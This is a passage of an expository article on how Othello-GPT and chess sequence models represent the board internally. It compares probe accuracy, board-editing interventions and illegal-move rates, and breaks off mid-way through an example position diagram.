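# Errors in the internal board states of Othello and chess sequence models

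## How a network that sees only moves can hold a board, and three ways to read its errors

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a list. Since 2021, researchers have trained such models on the moves of Othello and chess games, without showing them a board, and then looked inside them for a representation of the board. Board games suit this work because the moves determine what is on each square, so researchers can check any representation they find against the actual board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether such networks memorise surface statistics or model the process that produces the games. They found a representation of the board in their Othello-GPT that they could read and edit.

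The board that researchers read out of the networks is sometimes wrong, and the networks sometimes predict illegal moves. A network may sometimes predict an illegal move because it has the position wrong. To tell when this is the cause, researchers have to consider both how reliable their methods for reading the board are and what the training rewards.

### What the rules fix and what a move list leaves out

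In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every move must outflank the opponent, which means enclosing an unbroken straight row of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the same colour already on the board. The player then turns over all the enclosed discs. Players pass only when they have no legal move, and the game ends when neither player has one.

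An Othello game starts with White on D4 and E5 and Black on E4 and D5 (the letter is the column, the number the row). Black plays C4, which encloses D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it black. White answers C3, which encloses D4 on the diagonal between C3 and E5 and turns it back to white. The network's input is just "C4, C3", which contains no colours and does not include D4, even though the disc there has changed colour twice.

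Passing makes the bookkeeping worse. Li and colleagues gave their network sixty tokens (the units of its input and output), one for each square outside the centre and none for a pass. After a forced pass, then, one can no longer tell the colour of a move from its place in the list alone. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, did include a token for the pass. They also offer a compact notation, in which a game consists of a starting board $B_0$, a rule $U$ that updates the board after each move $m_k$, and a rule $V$ that returns the legal moves:

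$$B_k = U(m_k, B_{k-1}), \qquad \text{legal set after } k \text{ moves} = V(B_k).$$

$B_k$ is the board state after $k$ moves, meaning what is on each square. After the opening move C4, the legal moves are C3, C5 and E3.

In chess, the contents of the 64 squares and the side to move almost determine which moves are legal. Under the laws of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a player loses the right to castle (a joint move of king and rook) once the king has moved, or with a particular rook once that rook has moved. If a rook moves and later returns, the squares can look the same as before even though the right is lost, so the rule requires memory of the whole game. An en passant capture, in which a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares, is legal only on the next move. The rules on repeated positions and on long stretches without a capture or a pawn move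 also require memory, but they end the game or let a player claim a draw and don't make any move illegal.

If a network predicts an illegal castling move while every square of its internal board is correct, the error may be in how it tracks castling rights, which the squares don't record.

### From a list of moves to a prediction

In next-move prediction, the network receives the moves so far and returns a probability for every token. After C4, for example, it gives C3 33 percent and divides the rest among the other 59 squares. Othello-GPT first turns each move into a vector of 512 numbers, which then passes through eight layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier moves, a small feed-forward network transforms the result, and both add their output to the running vector. A last step converts the final vector into probabilities. The intermediate vectors, such as the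 512 numbers after layer five once the network has processed C4, are called activations.

A person would rebuild the board by replaying the game move by move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) points out that a transformer would need sixty layers to do this, one for each move of the longest game. The network has eight. If it has a board at all, it must compute it in a few steps that draw on many earlier moves at once. A board built this way can plausibly be wrong on one square and right on the other 63.

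### Reading the board, and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes it as a function $g$ from the representation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ to a property $z$. In Othello, $z$ is the content of a square. For example, a probe might take the 512 activations after the move C4 and return "black" for D4. To train the probe, researchers freeze the network, run many games through it, compute the true boards from the rules, and fit the probe to predict those boards from the activations. The simplest kind is linear, $\text{softmax}(W f_l(x))$, and chooses between black, white and empty for each square. The answers for all 64 squares make up the decoded board.

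The decoded board depends on both the probe and the network, so it can be wrong where the network is not. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe for black, white and empty got only about 75 percent of squares right on Othello-GPT. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player to move, reached 99.6 percent on the same network. Converting "mine" to "black" requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine two facts in that way. Most of the first probe's errors therefore came from the probe rather than the network.

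The opposite danger with a more powerful probe is that it may compute the board itself when the network does not. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about the nonlinear probes of the first Othello study. Belinkov describes a check, due to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which researchers train the probe on random labels. If the probe still scores well, it must have memorised them, and its success on the real labels is then weaker evidence that the network computed the board.

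Networks encode a good deal of information they don't use, so even a perfect score from a probe that only reads out what the network encodes doesn't show that the network uses it. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even though it was random noise with respect to the network's task.

To test whether the network uses the decoded board to pick its moves, researchers change the activations so that the decoded board changes, and check whether the predicted moves change to match. Suppose that after C4 they alter the activations until the probe returns white for D4. On the true board White may reply C3, C5 or E3. On the altered board the legal replies would be B4, C5, D6, E3 and F4. If the network uses this board to pick its moves, the probabilities of B4, D6 and F4 should rise and that of C3 should fall. Li and colleagues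 made such changes by gradient descent on the probe's output. Nanda and colleagues instead added a vector, $x' = x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the direction that stands for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

A successful intervention is much better evidence than a probe score that a network uses its internal board, but it is not a full account. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that an intervention may affect several features at once or produce the desired output along a path the network does not normally take, and that a direction found on one set of inputs may fail on another. The last problem matters for studying errors because a network may use its board in ordinary positions but rely on something else in the unusual ones where it makes mistakes.

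### What training rewards

Training adjusts the network so as to lower its average surprise at the moves that the training games contain. With $q(m \mid s)$ for the probability that the network gives to move $m$ after the list $s$, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss

$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log q(m_t \mid m_1, \ldots, m_{t-1})\right],$$

where the average runs over the training games. Now fix one list $s$ and let $p(m \mid s)$ be the frequency with which move $m$ follows it in those games. The expected loss at that point splits in two:

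$$-\sum_m p(m \mid s)\log q(m \mid s) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the games are, and no network can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. So the best possible network reproduces the distribution of next moves in the training games, and the rules of the game affect it only through those games.

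If the games consist of uniformly random legal moves, this optimum assigns probability $1/|V(s)|$ to each legal move and zero to all others, where $|V(s)|$ is the number of legal moves. After C4, C3, C5 and E3 each get a probability of one third, and the loss is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If a network instead gives one percent of its probability to illegal moves and splits the rest evenly among these three, its loss is about 0.01 higher. Training therefore discourages such errors, but only weakly once they are small.

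Accounts differ slightly on how Othello-GPT's training games were sampled. Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which would favour moves that lead to many different finished games. Nanda and colleagues write that the moves themselves were chosen uniformly. The second description is probably accurate, because the first method would require counting all the finished games below each move, which is hardly feasible. Under either method, the moves with nonzero probability are exactly the legal ones.

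Expert games give a different target. If strong players answered C4 with C3 or E3 and almost never with C5, the optimal prediction would give almost no probability to C5, a legal move, or to A1, an illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) make the same point about chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*: training a network to predict the next move in high-quality games does not let it separate illegal moves from merely bad ones.

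The exact optimum for expert games gives illegal moves zero probability in every position the games reach, because legal games contain none. But nearly every move list beyond the opening is new to the network, which must extend what it has learnt from similar lists, and the formula does not determine how. Many different sets of rules would fit expert games, because they show only a narrow selection of moves in a narrow selection of positions, whereas random games show which moves are available in all sorts of positions.

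The formula contains no board either. When the training games are uniformly random, the correct next-move prediction is the same for any two boards with the same legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) therefore classes squares that do not affect the legal moves as useless for that prediction, though they may matter later in the game. In expert games, such squares can matter for predicting the next move, because strong players may choose differently on two boards that allow the same moves.

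Researchers measure illegal predictions in two ways, and the figures are not interchangeable. The top-1 illegal rate is the share of positions in which the network's most probable move is illegal. Balogh and Jelasity call a model that always plays its most probable move sound if that move is legal after every legal list of moves that can be continued, so a single counterexample shows that the model is unsound. The illegal probability is the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves in a position. A network trained on expert games may almost always rank a strong, legal move first and still predict poorly which other moves are legal.

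### Three readings of an error

On the wrong-board reading, the network has and uses a board representation, but that representation is wrong in the case at hand. The illegal move would be legal on the board the network represents. For example, if that board still had D4 white after C4, B4 would be a legal reply.

On the no-board reading, no unified board guides the network's moves, so there is no internal board that could be wrong. The network relies on many local cues, and the probe collects scattered information into a board that exists only in the probe's output. Successful interventions do not rule this out by themselves. If editing one square in the network's activations shifts the predicted moves, then something about that square feeds into the prediction, but the network may still not combine all 64 squares into one board.

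According to the training-games reading, the network models how the training games go and departs from the rules where those games do not reveal them. This reading concerns the source of the errors, so it can be true whether or not the network has an internal board. For example, a network's board might shift towards familiar positions in unusual games, in which case the wrong-board reading would also be true.

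| Observation | Wrong-board reading | No-board reading | Training-games reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded board right, predicted move legal | Expected | Expected wherever local cues suffice | Expected in positions like those of the training games |
| Decoded board right, predicted move illegal | Rare; the fault must lie in applying the rules, or in history that the squares do not show | Expected, since the moves do not come from the decoded board | Expected in unusual positions, or where the games seldom show the legal alternatives |
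| Decoded board wrong, predicted move legal | Expected if the wrong square has no bearing on the move | Common, whether or not the wrong square bears on the move | Common, above all for moves that are usual in the training games |
| Decoded board wrong, predicted move illegal but legal on the decoded board | The typical error | About as often as chance and shared causes would produce | Possible, if the decoded board has slipped towards a more usual position |
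| Decoded board wrong, predicted move illegal on both boards | Rare | Expected | Expected if the move is usual in similar games |

The fourth row matters most, and Balogh and Jelasity ran this comparison on chess models. A match is stronger evidence when it is less likely to happen by chance. After C4, 57 of Othello's sixty tokens are illegal, and three of those 57 would be legal if D4 were white. A network that erred at random would pick one of those three about once in nineteen errors, so frequent matches there would be striking. Nanda and colleagues note that late in a game, any given empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move. One wrong disc can then easily make an illegal move look legal, so a match is much weaker evidence.

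An error in the decoded board can also match an illegal move even if the network doesn't use the board to predict moves, because an unusual game can disrupt both separately. A stronger test would be to correct the wrong square in the network's internal board and see whether the illegal move's probability falls.

A finding by Nanda and colleagues complicates the third row. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often has all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the full board is first correct. Yet changing the board in these late positions still changed the moves. The network may therefore compute moves in more than one way, so a conclusion about one error may not apply to another. Even a false board that the network demonstrably uses may not count as the network's own mistake unless further conditions are met, such as having a function acquired in training,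 which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses.

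## An Othello model trained on random games

Random games allow the clearest comparison of the three readings because they contain no strong players' habits for a network to imitate. The training-games reading is therefore unlikely to explain the network's illegal predictions, except in situations that random play seldom reaches. The remaining question is whether the network predicts illegal moves because its internal board is wrong or because it has none.

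### How often the first choice is illegal

Li and colleagues trained their eight-layer network on 20 million random games. On games not used in training, its top predicted move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

To test whether memorised games could explain the result, the researchers removed every game that starts with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. The new network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.02 percent of the time. Different move orders can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may have occurred in the training games. But the training data included none of the test games' move lists, and move lists are the network's only input.

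Later tests found higher rates. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the network that Li and colleagues released on 1,000 random games and found that its first choice was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions, or 0.06 percent. Nanda and colleagues report a fraction of 0.001 for the same network, which matches Garg's count after rounding. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained a network of the same design on 5 million games and got 0.2 percent. It is unclear why the original figure is so much lower than Garg's, but all of these rates are small.

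Garg also found that errors concentrate after forced passes, where 1.33 percent of the network's first choices were illegal, more than twenty times the overall rate. The input does not mark passes, so a network that inferred whose turn it was from the number of moves so far would swap the two players from then on and propose moves that only the opponent could make. The move list does contain indirect evidence of a pass, because if White plays twice in a row, the second move would have been illegal for Black. The network evidently uses this evidence most of the time, since 98.67 percent of its first choices after a pass were still legal.

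### The board in the activations

Li and colleagues first read the board with a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer that classifies each square as black, white or empty. Its error fell from 11.3 percent after the model's first layer to 1.7 percent after the seventh. On an untrained model, the same kind of probe never got below 25.4 percent, so the low error depends on what the model learnt and not just on the power of the probe.

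However, Garg calculated that 80 percent of squares can be guessed correctly from simple facts about the move list, such as which player placed each disc and how long ago, without working out which discs flip. A linear probe for black, white and empty reached only 74 percent in the same test, so its score is not evidence that the network computes which discs flip.

Nanda and colleagues coded discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which fits the structure of the game. Swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a network that uses this code can use one computation for both players' moves. An unflipped disc changes its label after every move, so the direction that marks a black disc reverses each time and a linear probe for black fails. Garg's linear probe for mine, yours and empty got 99 percent of squares right, compared with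 81 percent for guessing without flipping any discs.

Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier moves) that draw only on the moves of the player to move, and others that draw only on the opponent's. These heads switch between odd and even places in the list with each move. After a pass, they would draw on some of the wrong player's moves unless something else corrected them, which may partly explain the errors Garg found after passes.

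Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an eight-layer network on random games and fitted linear probes with both codings. The table shows their probe for mine, yours and empty next to the original nonlinear probe. Multiplying the error per square by 64 gives the number of wrong squares per board.

| After layer | Error of the nonlinear black/white/empty probe (Li and colleagues) | Wrong squares per board | Error of the linear mine/yours/empty probe (Hazineh and colleagues) | Wrong squares per board |
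|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 7.2 | 9.2% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 4.8 | 5.2% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 3.1 | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 2.2 | 1.7% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 1.5 | 0.9% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 1.2 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 7 | 1.7% | 1.1 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.6% | 2.9 | 0.5% | 0.3 |

Most of the remaining errors probably concern the colour of a disc rather than whether a square is empty. The move list includes every square that a player has filled, and Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from filled squares with 98.9 percent accuracy after the first layer's attention step. Colour takes longer to work out because later moves may have turned the disc.

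When a move flips a single disc, the decoded board usually shows the change clearly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) collected 1,000 positions in which the move played flips exactly one disc, and compared each move with another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc. The readings of the disc after the two moves differed by about 14 in log-odds, a factor of roughly a million in the odds of "mine" against "yours". All the positions came from moves 10 to 34, so the result does not cover the endgame.

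In the last layer, the nonlinear probe's error rises from 1.7 to 4.6 percent, but the linear probe for mine, yours and empty loses almost no accuracy. Its accuracy stays at 99.5 percent in the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, and Nanda and colleagues measured a fall from 99.6 to 99.5 percent. The network may therefore be losing information about which colour is to move, rather than part of the board. Converting "mine" into "black" requires that information, but the legal moves do not depend on it once the squares are coded by player.

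The form of the representation seems to change after layer six, since Baldwin found that a probe trained on that layer loses accuracy when applied to layers seven and eight. The network also stops using the board at about this point. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board in either of the last two layers, the predicted moves did not change, even though the board was as easy to read there as in any other layer.

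### What happens when researchers change the board

Li and colleagues edited one square at a time, in 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. Editing the activations for the latest move in a single layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc, presumably because attention brought back information from earlier, unedited moves. They therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth through the last.

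To score an edit, they counted the $N$ legal moves on the edited board, took the network's $N$ most probable moves, and added the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same boards. Because both lists contain $N$ moves, each illegal move included means a legal one is left out, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6 in 100 edited positions had any errors, and 0.06 means at most 3 in 100. The result for unreachable positions is stronger evidence because no training game contains those boards, so the network cannot have memorised their legal moves.

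Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector to the activations of each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and emptying a filled square left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit in both cases.

These experiments change one square, and in principle each square could feed separately into a collection of unrelated cues. Baldwin replaced the whole board. Running the linear probe backwards gives a full set of 512 activations for any desired board, and Baldwin wrote these over the network's own activations after a chosen layer, in about 28,000 combinations of two games. This erased everything the network had computed about the latest move up to that layer, except what the probe's 64 squares captured. The replacement worked best in layers four and five, and in the example shown the network still clearly separated the new board's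 legal moves from the illegal ones. This is hard to reconcile with the no-board reading, at least for ordinary positions. The match was not perfect, probably because the later layers still drew information from the original move list.

Two of Baldwin's failed edits caused wrong-board errors. In one position, Baldwin tried to turn A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. The directions for neighbouring squares overlap, so B2 turned black as well, and the network gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board Baldwin intended but illegal on the board the network now represented. In another position, Baldwin edited the activations so that the other player was to move. Later layers recomputed the board with some squares wrong, and the final prediction gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones.

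A probe can read a board state that the network does not use. Hazineh and colleagues also trained a network with a single layer. Its top move was legal about 95 percent of the time, and a linear probe read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger network. But editing that board had no effect on the moves, so this small network seems to choose them without using a board.

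### One wrong square per board, one illegal move in ten thousand

At its best layer, the nonlinear probe gets $64 \times 0.017 \approx 1.1$ squares wrong per position. The network's top predicted move is illegal once in 10,000 positions, or once in about 1,700 by Garg's count. If the network computed its moves from the board that this probe returns, illegal moves should be much more common. There are three possible explanations: the probe may misread squares that the network represents correctly, the wrong squares may not affect which moves are legal, or the network may compute its moves in some other way.

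Most of the differences between the decoded board and the true one come from errors in the probe. When the squares are labelled mine, yours or empty, the error on the same network drops to 0.4 percent, or 0.26 wrong squares per position. Better labels therefore remove about three quarters of the apparent mistakes, and at most about one board in four contains a wrong square. The remaining errors are harder to remove. Hazineh and colleagues still found 0.3 wrong squares per board, as did Cao and colleagues, who fitted their probe on far fewer games than Nanda and colleagues had available. More data for the probe would probably not help much, although a different kind of probe might.

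It is harder to tell whether the remaining wrong squares affect legality. In Li and colleagues' intervention cases, changing one disc altered the set of legal moves by 2.12 squares on average. As a rough estimate, if a wrong disc made one illegal move look legal in a position with ten legal moves, and the network treated all eleven alike, it would rank the illegal move first about one time in eleven. With 0.26 wrong squares per board, the top-1 illegal rate would be about 2.4 percent, forty times what Garg measured. Wrong squares in the decoded board must therefore cause fewer illegal moves than this estimate implies.

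One reason could be that the squares with errors are not typical. Training corrects the network only through its predicted moves, so errors should persist longest where they don't affect a move. The intervention cases may also overstate how much an average disc matters, since edits that leave the legal moves unchanged would have made poor test cases.

Another reason is that the probe gives only the most probable content of a square, while the network may also give weight to other contents. Suppose that after the opening move C4, the network's prediction is a mixture of 90 percent of the true board, where C3, C5 and E3 are legal, and 10 percent of the board with D4 white, where B4, C5, D6, E3 and F4 are legal. C5 and E3 then get 32 percent each, C3 gets 30 percent, and the three illegal moves get 2 percent each. The total illegal probability is 6 percent, but the first choice is legal by a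 wide margin. Even if the two boards had equal weight, C5 and E3 would still come first because they are legal on both. The top-1 illegal rate therefore misses nearly all such errors.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of how the network arrives at its moves, in which it first updates its board and then derives the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues tested this order by applying the network's last step to the activations after each layer. The top choice was illegal in 21.5 percent of positions after the first layer, 4.9 percent after the fifth, 0.4 percent after the seventh and 0.1 percent after the eighth. The illegal moves that are hardest to eliminate disappear in the layers where the board is nearly complete, as the account predicts. But almost four in five top choices are already legal after one layer, when the decoded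 board still has about six wrong squares.

In the second half of the game, the legal moves often emerge before the complete board. This could be because some squares don't affect which moves are legal, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with weaker requirements. One version required only 90 percent of the board, and another required only the squares that make each legal move possible, which are the discs to be enclosed and the disc at the far end. The legal moves still often emerged first. The researchers suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs.

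When Nanda and colleagues edited the network's internal board after move 30, they measured an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. Hazineh and colleagues found their own edits less effective late in the game and suggested that the network might then rely only on "surface statistics". However, they changed only one layer, while Nanda and colleagues changed every layer, so later layers had more opportunity to undo the edit in the Hazineh experiment. The network probably uses both its internal board and surface statistics in the endgame. If so, it can predict a legal move even when its internal board is wrong, and correcting the board would not change that prediction.

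### When the wrong squares occur

Li and colleagues grouped their probe results by how long each square had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size were least accurate on squares that had just changed and on squares that had not changed for a long time. The researchers concluded that there is a period of uncertainty before the network registers a change, and that the network later loses some of what it had represented.

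The first conclusion is plausible because the latest move can turn discs in several directions at once, and the network has only eight layers to compute the result. The second is less certain. A square can go unchanged for forty moves only if the game has lasted at least that long, and Nanda and colleagues found that board accuracy generally falls towards the end of the game. The effect of a square's age and the effect of the stage of the game may therefore be the same effect.

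Nanda and colleagues leave open why accuracy falls. Late in the game, the network may not compute the whole board because it can find the moves without it, or the board may have become too difficult, so the network learnt another way to find the moves. The labels may also contribute. Nanda and colleagues describe treating black as "mine" on odd moves and white as "mine" on even ones, which mislabels whose discs are whose after a pass, and Baldwin notes that passes happen mostly in the endgame. Some late "errors" could therefore come from wrong labels rather than from the network.

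### Illegal moves over a whole game

Cao and colleagues added up the probability that the released network gave to illegal moves at each step, instead of looking at its first choices. They did this over 1,000 games that the network generated, with each move drawn at random according to its predicted probabilities. They sorted the illegal moves into three classes, each of which would suggest a different fault if the moves came from a wrong internal board. Moves to an occupied square would suggest a mistake about which squares are filled, moves to an empty square that enclose nothing would suggest a wrong colour somewhere along a line, and moves that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn would suggest a mistake about whose turn it is.

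Their curve rises to 7.1 percent by move 58. The main text presents this as the probability that the next move is illegal, which would be hundreds of times the top-1 illegal rate. According to the appendix, however, the curve is cumulative. With $p(t')$ for the illegal probability at move $t'$, it shows

$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t} \bigl(1 - p(t')\bigr),$$

the chance that a game contains at least one illegal move by move $t$. If the probability were the same at every move, then $1-(1-p)^{58} = 0.071$ would give $p \approx 0.0013$, or 0.13 percent per move.

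That is compatible with a top-1 illegal rate of 0.01 percent because the two figures measure different things. In a position with ten legal moves, each gets a probability of nearly 10 percent, so an illegal probability of 0.13 percent, spread over the remaining squares, is far too small to put an illegal move first. The model could give illegal moves that much probability in every position of every game and still have a top-1 illegal rate of zero, and this would add only about 0.0013 to the loss. But such small probabilities add up over nearly sixty random draws.

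Illegal moves occurred in 11.5 percent of the games, a little more often than the curve suggests. The curve leaves out positions in which the player to move has to pass, and Garg's result suggests that passes cause trouble. It also drops each game after its first illegal move, so the later part of the curve includes only games with no earlier illegal move.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether illegal moves can be detected from the network's activations. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations after layer five, taken just after the network processed the replacement. The probe that distinguished legal from illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, and 0.5 is chance. A second probe, which also had to identify the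 type of violation, was right 78 percent of the time and did worst on moves to occupied squares.

They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations $z_t$ travel from one move to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2,$$

and compares this step length with the usual value at the same stage of legal games. After an illegal move the steps tend to be shorter than usual. The detector contrasts four steps from the suspect move onwards with the four before it, so it can only judge a move once several more have followed. Its AUROC was about 0.68 overall, about 0.76 for moves to an empty square that enclose nothing, and about 0.60 for moves to an occupied square. With the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of mistake, it caught about two thirds of illegal moves but also flagged about a third of legal ones.

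Measuring the steps in the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the 512 activations as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 8,192, improved the result to about 0.75. This was the best result from eight kinds of autoencoder, all scored on the same 500 games, so it may slightly overstate the improvement.

The experimenters inserted all the illegal moves in these tests. The network may have represented the board correctly and given the inserted move almost no probability, in which case the probe detects the network's reaction to an input that the rules exclude. The tests therefore show little about how the network produces illegal moves of its own. To study that, one would have to decode the board just before the illegal move in each of the 115 generated games that contained one, and check whether the move was legal on the decoded board. Cao and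 colleagues report no such comparison, and Garg gives only the number of illegal first choices, not the corresponding boards. For the network trained on random games, the edits establish that a wrong board can cause wrong moves, but nobody has yet traced the network's own illegal moves to a wrong board.

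## How a wrong square can arise from many local rules

Researchers have also taken apart the computation that produces the board in the random-game network, which shows where a wrong square could come from.

This is possible because the network's running vector is a sum. Every attention head adds something to it, and so does every neuron, a single unit of a feed-forward network (each layer has 2,048). The evidence about a square is therefore also a sum. Let $d_s$ be the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" on square $s$. Leaving out constant terms, the evidence after layer $L$ is

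$$d_s \cdot x_L = d_s \cdot e + \sum_{l \le L} \Big( \sum_h d_s \cdot a_{l,h} + \sum_n \phi_{l,n}\, d_s \cdot w_{l,n} \Big),$$

where $e$ is the vector for the latest move, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $\phi_{l,n}$ is how strongly neuron $n$ fires, and $w_{l,n}$ is the fixed vector that this neuron adds when it fires. On a filled square, a positive total means "mine" and a negative one "yours". Individual terms can be wrong as long as the total has the right sign.

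### Gathering the moves

The network first has to determine which squares are filled. According to the research note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the first layer has one neuron for each square outside the centre, and each fires when the latest move was on its square. Attention heads bring in the earlier moves. One head fetches the previous move, another fetches the move before that, and others attend to every second move further back, and so to all the earlier moves of one player. The note traces the first two heads in detail, but its account of the rest is conjecture.

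In the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, most heads in the first six layers follow one player's moves. These heads make up about 62 percent of layer one, 75 percent of layer two, nearly all of layers three and four, and 87 percent of layers five and six. The share drops to 22 percent in layer seven and 27 percent in layer eight, the two layers where editing the internal board state no longer affects the predicted moves. The early heads attend to moves from the whole game, while the later ones attend mostly to recent moves.

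These heads supply the colour each disc had when a player placed it, but not whether it has flipped since. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe for flips had an F1 score of 75 after the first layer and 97 after the sixth, out of a maximum of 100. This score penalises both missed flips and false alarms. When they removed the "flipped" signal for one disc, the predicted moves largely changed to fit a board on which that disc had not flipped. Measured against that board, the predictions had 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

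He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found similar components in a smaller, six-layer network. Some respond to a move on a particular square that flips the next disc in a particular direction, such as to the right. Others, in the middle layers, represent the content of a single square.

### A rule that is usually right

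In *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, Jennifer Lin and other student researchers examine a single second-layer neuron to find out how the network computes which discs flip. The neuron fires when the latest move was E1 and both E2 and E3 are filled, and it pushes E2, E3 and E4 towards "yours". (The note labels E1 to E4 as A4 to D4 because it uses letters for rows and counts columns from zero.) The opponent moves next, so "yours" here means the player who has just played E1. The neuron's output amounts to a guess that the new disc on the top edge has captured the discs below it. The rule doesn't have to include a check that E4 is filled, because E4 is a centre square and is always filled.

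The neuron fired in 44 of 50 test games when a player took E1. In 37 of those 44 games, E2 and E3 both belonged to that player after the move. In the six games where the neuron did not fire, E2 or E3 was still empty. In five of those six, a first-layer neuron that fires when E2 is empty appears to suppress the E1 neuron.

In the other seven games, the neuron fired even though the move on E1 had captured discs along a different line and E2, E3 or both still belonged to the opponent. In five of these games, the probe at some point assigned a probability above 80 percent to the wrong owner of a square. Later layers corrected all of these errors, by the fifth layer at the latest.

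The neuron probably contributed to these temporary errors, but it can't have caused all of them. In two of the five games, the wrong reading was already there after the first layer, before the neuron had acted. The note includes no test of whether the right answer appears sooner with the neuron switched off.

Even when the rule is right, it is only one of several contributions. In the position where the researchers first noticed the neuron, it supplied about 37 percent of the second layer's shift of E3 towards "yours". Two other neurons that push several squares in the same column towards "yours" supplied another 30 percent.

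Lin and colleagues suggested that the network computes the whole board by adding up many rules of this kind. The E1 rule does not carry over to other columns, so each part of the board would need its own rules. The researchers could not rule out that the network also learns a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only a collection of independent heuristics. This guess extrapolates far from one rule worked out in detail, although it fits the way squares switch back and forth between layers.

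### From the board to the legal moves

The second half of the computation also relies on local detectors. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns on the board, each a line along which a move can enclose discs. For 75.2 percent of these patterns, they found a single neuron in layers five to seven that detects the pattern almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Under a looser standard, the share was 90.6 percent.

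*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh and colleagues, extends this work to all neurons. The researchers fitted each neuron with a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron fires from at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 percent). The other neurons may follow rules that take more than four questions to express, or they may not follow rules of this kind.

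When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with the trees that describe them, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers six and seven. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

A more specific experiment tested whether the model uses each neuron for the pattern that the neuron's tree describes. For each of the sixty playable squares, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They disabled the neurons that respond to one pattern. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7 percent of positions where only that pattern made the move legal, and in 9.4 percent of positions where only the other pattern did. For the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 block,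 the figures were 34.4 and 7.9 percent.

The neurons thus do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions the move keeps more than a tenth of its probability when they are disabled, so the network must have other ways to detect it. Disabling them also raised the share of positions in which an illegal move ranked among the top $N$ choices, where $N$ is the number of legal moves, from 0.004 to 0.6 percent. The researchers did not edit the board, so an illegal prediction can probably also arise when the board is right but the network fails to detect a line on it.

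### One wrong disc, followed to the legal moves

The position below is an invented example, not a recorded failure of the network. It arises after the moves D3, E3, F2, E2, F3, C3, D2, D6, E6 and E1, with Black to move.

```
    A B C D E F G H
1   . . . . W . . .
2   . . . W B B . .
3   . . W B B B . .
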